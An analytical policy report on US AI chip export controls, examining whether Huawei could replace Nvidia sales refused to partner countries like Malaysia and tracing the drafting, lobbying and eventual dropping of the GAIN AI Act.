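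Defenders of the backfill argument can reply that the fear of a future refusal is enough to make a country start looking for a second chip supplier. Brad Smith of Microsoft made a similar point about customers in Poland, and it is plausible for Malaysia, whose government has talked about technological independence for some time. If so, an unpredictable policy could do as much damage as a strict one.

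The November 2026 rule is a more direct test because it restricted sales to countries that had been buying freely. Nvidia suspended deliveries to South-East Asia (The National, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, 2026). Malaysia first told data centers to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, November 18, 2026). Anwar then said that the curbs would not change the country's ties with Beijing (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties*, 2026). On December 1 he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on what US companies produce there, but would not agree to keep Chinese companies out (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

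So far Malaysia has tried to keep both suppliers, though a few weeks is too short to redesign a data center around another company's chips.

### How many chips Huawei can make, and how good they are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and is on course to sell 5.9 million in 2026. These counts understate Nvidia's lead because its chips are much more powerful.

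Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' output into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. For the Ascend 910C, which can't natively work in the 8-bit format, it uses speed on 16-bit numbers instead. On this measure, Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

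The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR, one of the chip's two versions, more favorably, somewhere between the H100 and H200. Much of the difference between these assessments probably comes from the number format used. The 950 performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, close to the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, so the two chips look about equal when each uses its fastest format.

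Price makes the comparison closer. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed matters to customers who mainly want to run finished models, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading from memory. Ascends may therefore be good enough for a ministry that needs a chatbot for its staff, but probably not for a company training a leading model.

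Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system that can link 8,192 is due by the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. But distant chips communicate through shared parts of the network, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system.

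Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, rejected this claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

Two bottlenecks explain most of the gap, and both stem largely from US-led controls on China. The first is chipmaking equipment. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Larger chips would help, but they are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei used less silicon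 in the 950 than in the 910C.

The second is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and smuggled in more. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by memory source:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
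| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that China can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, and the figure for Chinese HBM is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

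The chip Malaysia was considering, the 910C, relies on the foreign stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei could probably deliver a first order, but a country that wanted more 910Cs in 2028 to expand its data center might not be able to get them.

Some past forecasts of Huawei's output fell below later estimates, which gives the argument some support. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, put Huawei's likely 2025 output at only 200,000 to 300,000 high-end chips, as Tom's Hardware reported. It also tested its conclusion with what it called "very aggressive" assumptions, starting with 800,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that year's output at exactly 800,000. In 2025, Bloomberg forecast that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and at most 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double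 Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies about 3 million dies, at two per chip.

But the think tank was close on the ratio of Huawei's computing power to Nvidia's. It calculated that even on the aggressive assumptions, the ratio would be about 4% in 2026. Skeptics underestimated how much Huawei's factories could produce, but Nvidia grew so fast that the error had little effect on the ratio.

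SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, erred in the opposite direction when it forecast that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. SMIC may still be able to make that many, but the dies are of little use without memory.

### Whether Huawei would export them

Huawei is trying to sell abroad. Its cloud chief for Latin America said it was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). It has also bid to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was preparing a counterbid. On November 30, 2026, Huawei Cloud began renting Ascend 950 computing power to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). The launch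 came days after Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia, but Huawei had announced the timetable in September, before the American rule came out.

Renting avoids some of the difficulty of exporting, because foreign customers can use Ascend chips without buying them. But it doesn't increase the supply of chips, so a chip serving a customer in Brazil is unavailable to one in Shenzhen.

Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make. At its annual conference in September 2026, the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already had for the 950PR (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*). Analysts told AP that Chinese developers still often rely on American chips to train models (*Huawei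 unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

By a rough calculation, Huawei would need more than half of its annual chip output to match a partner country's order for 100,000 Nvidia chips if Washington refused the sale. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 amount to 23 million H100 equivalents, an average of 3.9 each, so the order comes to about 390,000 H100 equivalents. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to half an H100, so Huawei would have to supply nearly 800,000 of them.

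Chinese demand is harder to estimate. The market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would capture about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100 equivalents, all Chinese chipmakers together would make about 1.1 million, and the whole Chinese market would be about 2.2 million. Chinese demand would then exceed Huawei's output by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents.

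TrendForce may have been counting money or chips instead of computing power, so the 2.2 million estimate could be far from the true figure. But even if the true figure were half as large, Chinese customers would still buy everything that Chinese companies make. Huawei could fill the 390,000 order from a surplus only if Chinese demand were no more than about 710,000, a third of the estimate.

Huawei could also export at the expense of its Chinese customers. Beijing might want it to, for the sake of influence abroad. The results depend mainly on how much it would be willing to divert:

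| Assumption for 2026 | Available for export, in H100s | Share of the 390,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei serves Chinese customers first | 0 | 0% |
| Huawei exports 10% of its output | 88,000 | 23% |
| Huawei exports 25% of its output | 220,000 | 56% |
| Huawei exports 25%, and output is at the top of Epoch AI's range | 345,000 | 88% |
| Huawei exports 25%, but has no foreign memory | 125,000 | 32% |

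These figures favor Huawei because they compare the chips' rated speeds. Huawei's software is less mature, so customers probably get less actual performance from each chip.

The Malaysian project is much smaller. If the government spent the entire $494 million on 910C chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 24,700. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.79 of an H100, so the order would come to about 19,500 H100 equivalents, or about 2% of Huawei's 2026 output. The price could be much lower, since dividing Huawei's expected AI chip revenue by its estimated output gives about $8,000 a chip. At that price, the same budget would take between 5% and 6% of its output. But much of the money would go on buildings, servers and software, which would make the order smaller.

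Huawei can therefore supply a few national projects like Malaysia's or Egypt's, but it can't replace Nvidia across the partner countries. The Diffusion Rule capped each country at about 50,000 H100s, and Huawei's total output for 2026 would match the caps of fewer than 18 countries.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that Huawei needs only a few projects at first. It could point later buyers to a working data center in Kuala Lumpur, and its overseas customers would help it find faults in its products. This is a reason to compete hard for such projects, but a much weaker reason to oppose a limit on orders for several hundred thousand chips, which Huawei can't fill.

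### Whether customers who switch would stay

Nvidia keeps its customers mainly through CUDA, the software platform programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Developers have spent years writing and tuning programs for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

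Such software can matter as much as the chip. On one Nvidia system, changing only the program that serves a model to users raised output nearly fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (small pieces of text) per second per chip.

The backfill argument depends on lock-in to make the loss of a customer permanent, but lock-in also makes the customer slower to leave. A company whose programs run on Nvidia's CUDA has good reason to wait for a license, or rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company, before it rewrites everything for Huawei's CANN. If switching is easy, the same customer can switch back when Washington lifts the limit, so Nvidia can't argue that the loss would be both quick and permanent.

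The argument is stronger for buyers that have little AI software of their own. A government building its first national system has no CUDA programs to rewrite. Its engineers may learn CANN first, and its ministries may come to depend on applications that Huawei's partners tuned for Ascends. The hardware also makes switching harder, because Huawei sells its chips as part of large systems with its own networking, and a customer can't simply plug Nvidia chips into them. For these buyers, an early sale by Huawei may well lead to later ones.

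Even so, customers can stay with Huawei only if it delivers the chips they need. Unlike earlier Ascends, the newer 950 can run programs in a style closer to Nvidia's, so a customer that had tuned its software for the 910C might have to rewrite some of it even if it stayed with Huawei. Huawei is also making Ascends work with PyTorch and other common tools, which makes it easier for customers to switch from Nvidia and should also make it easier for them to leave Huawei.

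Epoch AI thinks CANN could catch up, because controls on China push Chinese AI companies onto Huawei's Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei then fixes. More foreign users would help a little, but leading Chinese developers are far more demanding customers than a telecoms company running a government chatbot. Most of this improvement would happen whether or not Washington limited sales to partners.

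### What a lost sale costs the United States

At $40,000 a chip, an order for 100,000 chips is worth $4 billion. That is about 3.5% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, or less than 1% of annual revenue at that rate. If limits blocked the order while the chip shortage lasted, other buyers would take most of the chips, so the loss to Nvidia's research budget would be close to zero. The loss would be larger if many countries faced limits at once.

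The gain would matter more to Huawei itself. Selling 100,000 chips at $20,000 each would bring in $2 billion, a sixth of its expected AI chip revenue for 2026. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so it would gain little from another one. A Malaysian contract wouldn't supply the memory and better manufacturing equipment it lacks.

The security risks are harder to assess. American officials told Malaysian officials that they worried about Huawei hardware handling intelligence material, including information from other governments. One small data center would be enough to create that risk, so Huawei's low output does not remove it. The concern is much weaker for a commercial data center that runs shopping apps.

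The backfill argument also leaves out a benefit to Washington. As long as Huawei can't meet demand at home, each chip it exports is one fewer for Chinese AI companies. If Huawei filled the whole 390,000-chip order, it would export 44% of its output for the year. An American official mainly concerned with limiting Chinese developers' computing power might not object to those exports.

Whether the losses outweigh the protection depends on the limit's purpose. If Washington wants to stop chips from reaching China through Malaysia, Malaysia buying Huawei's Ascend chips doesn't defeat that purpose, because China already had those chips. If it wants to keep a partner country's total computing power low, Ascend chips undermine the limit, but only in proportion to what Huawei can deliver. If it wants to keep Malaysia politically close to the United States, the limit could fail after a single Huawei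 contract.

### Why sales to China are a different case

Huang has also applied a version of this argument to China itself, saying that selling chips there would keep the country dependent on American technology, as The National noted. The evidence that a rival fills the gap is much better for China. In 2024 Huawei made a reported 200,000 Ascend chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to an earlier Epoch AI article. Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market that year, and Bernstein analysts expected its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years. By September 2026 Eric Xu of Huawei was saying that Ascends outsold Nvidia's chips in China, as the Russian outlet ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu relied on Huawei's own data, but Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also described Nvidia as retreating.

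There is little reason to expect the same in partner countries. The Chinese government has been pushing companies to buy domestic chips, and governments in countries such as Poland and the United Arab Emirates have no reason to do that. Huawei's Chinese customers also have less to fear from the Ascend guidance because their access to American technology is already limited. And the controls aim to restrict China's computing power, so the security case for refusing a sale is stronger there, even if Huawei takes the business.

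Huawei's supply is limited, so its sales in China also use up chips that it might otherwise export. American sales to China could free up some of those chips. If Chinese companies bought 390,000 H200s and cut their Ascend orders by the same amount of computing power, Huawei could fill the hypothetical partner order and still meet its remaining orders in China. In reality, Chinese companies are short of chips and would probably keep buying Ascends as well.

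Backfill therefore becomes more likely as more American chips go to China, for any given limit on partners. Nvidia's position is consistent, since it wants to sell in both places and would compete in partner countries with any Ascends Huawei had left over. A government that relaxed controls on China while limiting sales to partners would give Huawei both spare chips and customers for them. Cutting off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, as the November 2026 rule does, should instead increase their demand for Ascends and leave fewer to export.

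### Short limits, permanent caps and limits that China accepts

This argument depends on how long a limit lasts, because Huawei's output is growing. If a limit lasts only a year or two, Huawei is unlikely to replace US chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Most buyers in partner countries would probably wait or rent. The danger is that a few governments choosing their first supplier during those years could pick Huawei, but Washington could license sales to those projects.

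A permanent cap is riskier because China's memory makers are expanding quickly. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be no more than 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese demand will have grown by then too, but a company making 15 million could supply 390,000 to an important foreign customer without much trouble. Huawei also plans to start stacking layers of logic circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030 to get around its lack of advanced equipment.

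A data center operator facing a cap with no end date has more reason to learn Huawei's CANN software than one expecting American chips in 18 months. It also has less reason to follow US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips if compliance will never earn it a larger allowance. Washington could reduce the risk that buyers turn to Huawei by raising the cap as Huawei's output grows, or by letting countries earn more chips, as the Diffusion Rule did to some extent. It would also have to keep restricting China's access to memory and chipmaking equipment, since those controls are the main reason Huawei can't fill the gap now.

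The argument that Huawei would take the lost sales would mostly no longer apply if the United States and China agreed on how much computing power a third country could have from any supplier. A refused buyer could not legally turn to Huawei, so Nvidia would lose sales without Huawei gaining them. The companies could still object to the lost revenue, and the partner country could object that nobody had asked it.

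The dispute would then be about cheating. Each side would need to know how many chips the other was shipping, which is harder for Huawei's Ascends than for Nvidia's chips, since outsiders can't even establish where Huawei gets its memory. The agreement would also have to cover rented chips, or Huawei Cloud could serve the capped country from data centers in China. And it would have to bind Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, which are expanding production. In this case, the companies' warnings about Huawei are a reason to negotiate a limit with Beijing, and to check that it complies, before giving up on the limit itself.

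## The GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers

Less than four months after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Congress took up another limit on chip exports, this time on the grounds that American companies were waiting for AI chips while chipmakers sold them abroad. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act) would have required sellers to offer certain chips to American buyers before exporting them. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes.

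The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority mainly over buyers in China, so most of the lobbying on it is evidence about limits on sales to China rather than sales to partner countries. But the first draft would also have required licenses for chips going to some partner countries, and the last draft would have let large American cloud companies ship chips to partner countries without a license.

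### How a right of first refusal would have worked

The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies and individuals a right of first refusal over AI chips that a Chinese company, for example, wanted to buy. Americans would have had the chance to buy the chips before the owner could sell them to that company.

Banks and Warren filed their amendment on September 2, 2025. As printed in the Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a chipmaker that had decided to sell to a covered country to first publish a notice with the price and quantity. American buyers would have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips at that price, and the chipmaker would have to give them priority over the foreign customer. Several small buyers could combine their requests to match the full quantity.

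The chipmaker would then apply to BIS for an export license and certify that it had done all this. It also had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS had to deny any application that lacked the certification. It could still deny an application that had one.

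The backlog condition was stricter than the right of first refusal. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* described the measure as short of an export ban, since American companies would only get the chance to buy first. But even if American buyers turned down a shipment during a shortage, the seller could not truthfully certify that it had no backlog while any of them was still waiting for a comparable chip.

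The amendment covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 2,400 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 1.6. It also covered weaker chips if their performance density was high enough, or if their memory or their connections to other chips were fast enough. It covered Nvidia's H20, the less powerful chip the company sold in China, because of its fast memory.

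A TPP of 4,800, where the strictest existing controls generally begin, appeared only in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that BIS should deny export licenses for chips at or above that level. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, offered a matching House amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which added 4,800 to the definition of a covered chip. This made little practical difference, because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would need an area of more than 3,000 square millimeters, over three times that of an H100, to have a density below 1.6.

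### Whether the bill ever put American buyers ahead of allies

In early September, Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that the bill would put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones, including those in Europe and the United Kingdom, and would bar chipmakers from exporting chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to any country. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supported the bill, also described it broadly at first. MacKenzie wrote in the group's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that sellers would have to fill American orders before selling advanced chips "abroad".

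The Banks-Warren amendment did neither of these things. It required certification only for sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern". The second group was countries that the Director of National Intelligence assessed as hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A sale to Germany or Britain needed no certification or license. The 4,800 line appeared only in the nonbinding opinion.

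Tom's Hardware may have been working from another draft, because its list of certifications includes a promise that foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American companies outside their home market, which is not in the Banks-Warren amendment. It was probably the draft in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill from Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) covered Wicker's proposal on September 8. A day later, Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) described a bill that included a similar promise but applied only to embargoed countries and countries that host their facilities. If any draft put allies behind American buyers, it probably lasted about a week.

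The bill reached beyond China, as early reports said. The Banks-Warren amendment required a license to ship covered chips anywhere outside country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. Those groups contain most close partners but exclude some countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand, to which American companies could at the time ship AI chips without a license. The bill did not tell BIS how to review license applications, though its sense of Congress suggested denying them for powerful chips. A partner could also become a country of concern through an intelligence assessment, perhaps for letting China build a naval base, and American buyers would then have had priority over buyers there.

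Most accounts of the text the Senate passed on October 9 give the narrower scope. Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill* refers to sales to entities of countries of concern, and ARI now used the same phrase in MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*, however, mentions license applications without limiting them by destination, and includes the promise about competition abroad. The September texts already limited the certification by country, so the Senate's version most likely did too.

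The larger change for partner countries came on October 23, two weeks after the vote, when Banks announced revisions to the bill. He said they had made it "stronger in a lot of ways" without altering its intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). On October 31, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). On November 6, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

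| Clause | Banks-Warren amendment, September 2 | H.R. 5885, October 31 | S. 3150, November 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License required for | All destinations outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Buyers located in a country of concern, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Countries behind American buyers | Embargoed countries, and hosts of their military or intelligence facilities | Groups D:5 and E, Macau and Hong Kong | Same as H.R. 5885 |
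| TPP of 4,800 | Nonbinding opinion | Part of the chip definition | Part of the chip definition |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Time for American buyers to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| "Backlog" | Undefined | Documented requests the seller can't fill within standard lead times | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Price in the public notice | Required | Left to BIS | Seller may withhold it |
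| Chips made only for a company's internal use | Covered | Covered | No certification needed |
| License exemption for trusted American companies | None | Yes | Yes |

Banks had grounds for calling the new version stronger. The September amendment required certification based on where the chips were going, so shipments to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia needed a license but no certification. The new bills based the requirement on the buyer's home country instead, so American buyers had priority over a Chinese-owned buyer wherever the chips were delivered. They also required sellers to certify that an export would not cause a backlog in the next 12 months.

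Other changes to the bill helped the industry. It no longer covered gaming chips, and American buyers had to take real steps to complete a purchase within 15 business days, so a company could not block a sale to China just by expressing interest. The definition of backlog mattered most. If the normal wait for a new AI chip was nine months, an American customer who had waited six did not count as part of a backlog.

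The revision removed the new license requirement for partner countries. Existing BIS rules still applied to chip exports to places such as Saudi Arabia, but some exporters were no longer subject to them.

### The exemption for trusted American companies

Both autumn bills created a "trusted United States person" status. A company with this status could send AI chips without the otherwise required BIS license to any country not on the list of concern. The company had to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were running.

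To qualify, the company would need physical and cyber security measures to prevent diversion, and an annual audit or attestation. Entities based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. It also could not install most of its covered computing power outside the United States. The Senate bill added a preference for chips from factories that supported the revival of American manufacturing.

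In late 2025 BIS required licenses for AI chips going to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where hyperscalers had large plans. With the exemption, Microsoft could have equipped its own data center in Abu Dhabi without waiting for BIS to approve each shipment. An Emirati company buying the same chips for a building next door would still have needed a license, as would a joint venture in which the Emirati partner owned the chips.

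These terms were much better than the ones hyperscalers had rejected in January. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, a hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Saudi Arabia. Under the GAIN AI Act, it could have put close to 500,000 there, because the only remaining limit was that half had to stay in the United States, which Microsoft already expected to do.

The clause applied to ownership of the chips, so the hyperscaler could rent them to local customers. At the time, BIS did not treat renting chips to Chinese customers as an export either. The bills did not change that, though BIS could choose to address it in the standards for trusted companies.

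The U.S. House of Representatives bill waived the license requirements in sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the export regulations, while the U.S. Senate bill waived those in 742.4 and 744.23. BIS had put its main license requirement for AI chips in 742.6. Read literally, the Senate bill may have left in place the rule it was supposed to lift, although negotiators could easily have fixed this.

### One quarter's chips under each version

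Suppose Nvidia can make at most 100,000 chips of one model in a quarter. American customers have ordered 95,000, a German cloud company 15,000 and a Chinese company 10,000, so orders exceed supply by 20,000. Suppose also that Nvidia fills foreign orders in full whenever the law allows, and that BIS would otherwise license the Chinese sale.

| Rule | American buyers | German buyer | Chinese buyer | American orders left waiting |
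|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priority for anyone | 75,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Priority over all foreign buyers, as in early press reports | 95,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Banks-Warren amendment | 85,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| H.R. 5885 or S. 3150 | 85,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The actual bills would have halved the American shortage. The remaining 10,000 orders would have waited because Nvidia was supplying Germany, which no version of the bills prevented.

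The two bottom rows match for somewhat different reasons. Under the September amendment, the waiting American orders count as a backlog, so BIS must refuse the Chinese sale. Under the later bills, they might not count as a backlog if Nvidia will fill them next quarter and customers normally wait that long. Nvidia would still have to offer the 10,000 chips to American buyers first, and those already waiting would presumably take them. If they declined, Nvidia would also have to certify that making chips for China would not reduce critical production capacity for American customers, which is hard to do when supply is fixed.

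If the buyer were Malaysian instead of German, the two versions would have had different results. The September amendment would have required a license, which BIS could grant or refuse. The November bill would have allowed the sale without a license unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. In that case, American customers would have had priority over the buyer, as they would over the Chinese company.

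The bill also gave American buyers priority for chips they planned to use abroad. If 30,000 of the 95,000 chips were for a hyperscaler's site in Saudi Arabia, the hyperscaler would have the same right of first refusal as a startup in Ohio, and as a trusted company it could then ship those chips abroad without a license. Only the half-at-home requirement kept much of the hardware in the country.

### Who supported the bill, and why

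Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act from the start. In a statement to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "doomer science fiction" that nobody should revive, and denied that its sales worldwide deprived American customers of anything. It said those sales enlarged the market for other American businesses, and accused "pundits" of feeding Congress fake news about supply. The comparison with the Diffusion Rule made some sense in September, when the bill contained a license requirement for much of the world, but little by November. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the bill.

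The hyperscalers did not publicly join Nvidia, their chip supplier, in opposing the bill. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it into final NDAA* reported that Microsoft publicly supported it. Amazon's support became known only through press reports of its private statements, and Google and Meta took no public position. All four companies depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, which may explain why only Microsoft spoke publicly, but Google's and Meta's silence is poor evidence of what they wanted.

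Under the bill, Microsoft and Amazon would get chips ahead of Chinese cloud companies that compete with them in Asia, and the exemption would relax the rules for their own data centers in partner countries. Their support for this limit on China therefore doesn't show that hyperscalers will accept limits on partners. Microsoft had likewise opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps but not its security standards.

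Anthropic also supported the bill, and stood to gain from it for the same reasons as from the Diffusion Rule.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, supported the bill by arguing that while supply was short, every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers and companies could not use. That argument applies equally to chips sold to Germany, but ARI continued to support a bill that did not restrict those sales. Denying chips to China was a large part of the bill's appeal, and Banks described it as a way to curb exports to foreign adversaries.

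The White House sided with Nvidia. David Sacks, its AI and crypto adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the measure would interfere with global sales of American chips and with recent deals on sales to China. Sacks also warned that China was quickly becoming less reliant on American chips, and he wanted looser export controls, especially for allies. His wish for looser controls for allies gave little reason to oppose the autumn bills, which made it easier for American cloud companies to export to partners.

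Two Washington think tanks published critiques of the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* claimed that it would bring back key features of the Diffusion Rule, and cited the right of first refusal as one similarity. But the Diffusion Rule contained no such right; it capped countries' imports whether or not American buyers were waiting for chips. The closest similarities were the September license requirement, which the sponsors removed, and a requirement they added that a favored American company keep half its computing power in the United States.

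Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recognized that the certification would apply to only about two dozen countries. It recommended that Washington concentrate on clean energy for data centers, attracting AI engineers and promoting innovation. The point about energy is serious, because a company with no electricity for its next data center gains nothing from getting chips sooner. But Congress could have addressed energy and also given American buyers priority, which would still have helped companies that had power but lacked chips.

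### Whether exports displaced American orders

An export deprives an American buyer of a chip only if the buyer is waiting for one and the exported chip used factory time, memory or other parts that could have gone into the chip the buyer wants.

The sponsors could cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the first point. He told investors in 2025 that people in the industry were saying "everything is sold out" and that AI startups were scrambling for capacity. Transformer reported that Nvidia later said this was about renting chips from cloud companies, not buying them from Nvidia. Cloud companies can run out of chips to rent because they lack buildings or power, even if Nvidia has delivered every chip they ordered. But a cloud company whose chips are all rented out will usually want to buy more, so Huang's remark still suggests strong demand for new ones.

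Nvidia said in a September statement that H20 sales to China had no effect on its ability to supply the H100, H200 or Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. This is plausible for H20s it had already made, since American customers had little reason to want them when they could buy better chips. It is less convincing for new H20s, which belong to the same family as the H100 and would compete with other chips for some of the same manufacturing capacity. Nvidia was also developing the B30A for the Chinese market. MacKenzie described it as a Blackwell chip more powerful than the H100. Every B30A would have used parts that Nvidia could have put into Blackwell chips for American customers.

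Nvidia's broader claim, that its sales around the world do not deprive American customers of anything, cannot be true in a quarter when its suppliers are working at full capacity. The claim is easier to defend over several years. More foreign orders give Nvidia a reason to commit to larger purchases and its suppliers a reason to expand, so American customers may eventually get more chips too.

Sales to China were probably not the main reason buyers were waiting for chips. Nvidia's latest revenue forecast assumes no sales of data center computing products in China, yet manufacturers have been struggling to meet demand. Sales to Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia also use up capacity, and the bill gave American buyers no priority over buyers there.

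ARI was right that exports could displace American orders, at least while factories were full, and Nvidia was right to doubt that its H20 sales were displacing many. The number of orders affected is unknown because Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers and their wait times. The bill would have produced some of that information by requiring sellers to post notices and letting American companies respond. If no American buyer had responded, Nvidia would have had good evidence for its position.

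### From the Senate vote to the final defense bill

The Senate passed its version of the NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the industry's efforts to block the act. The vote was on the entire defense bill, so it doesn't show that 77 senators wanted the chip provision.

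The House had passed nothing comparable, because Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's amendment never got a floor vote, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the provision. During this period the sponsors introduced their revised bills, with friendlier terms for American cloud companies, presumably to win support. By early December, people familiar with the talks were telling Nextgov/FCW that the provision would probably be dropped. The final agreement left it out, as MeriTalk reported, and President Trump signed the NDAA on December 18 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

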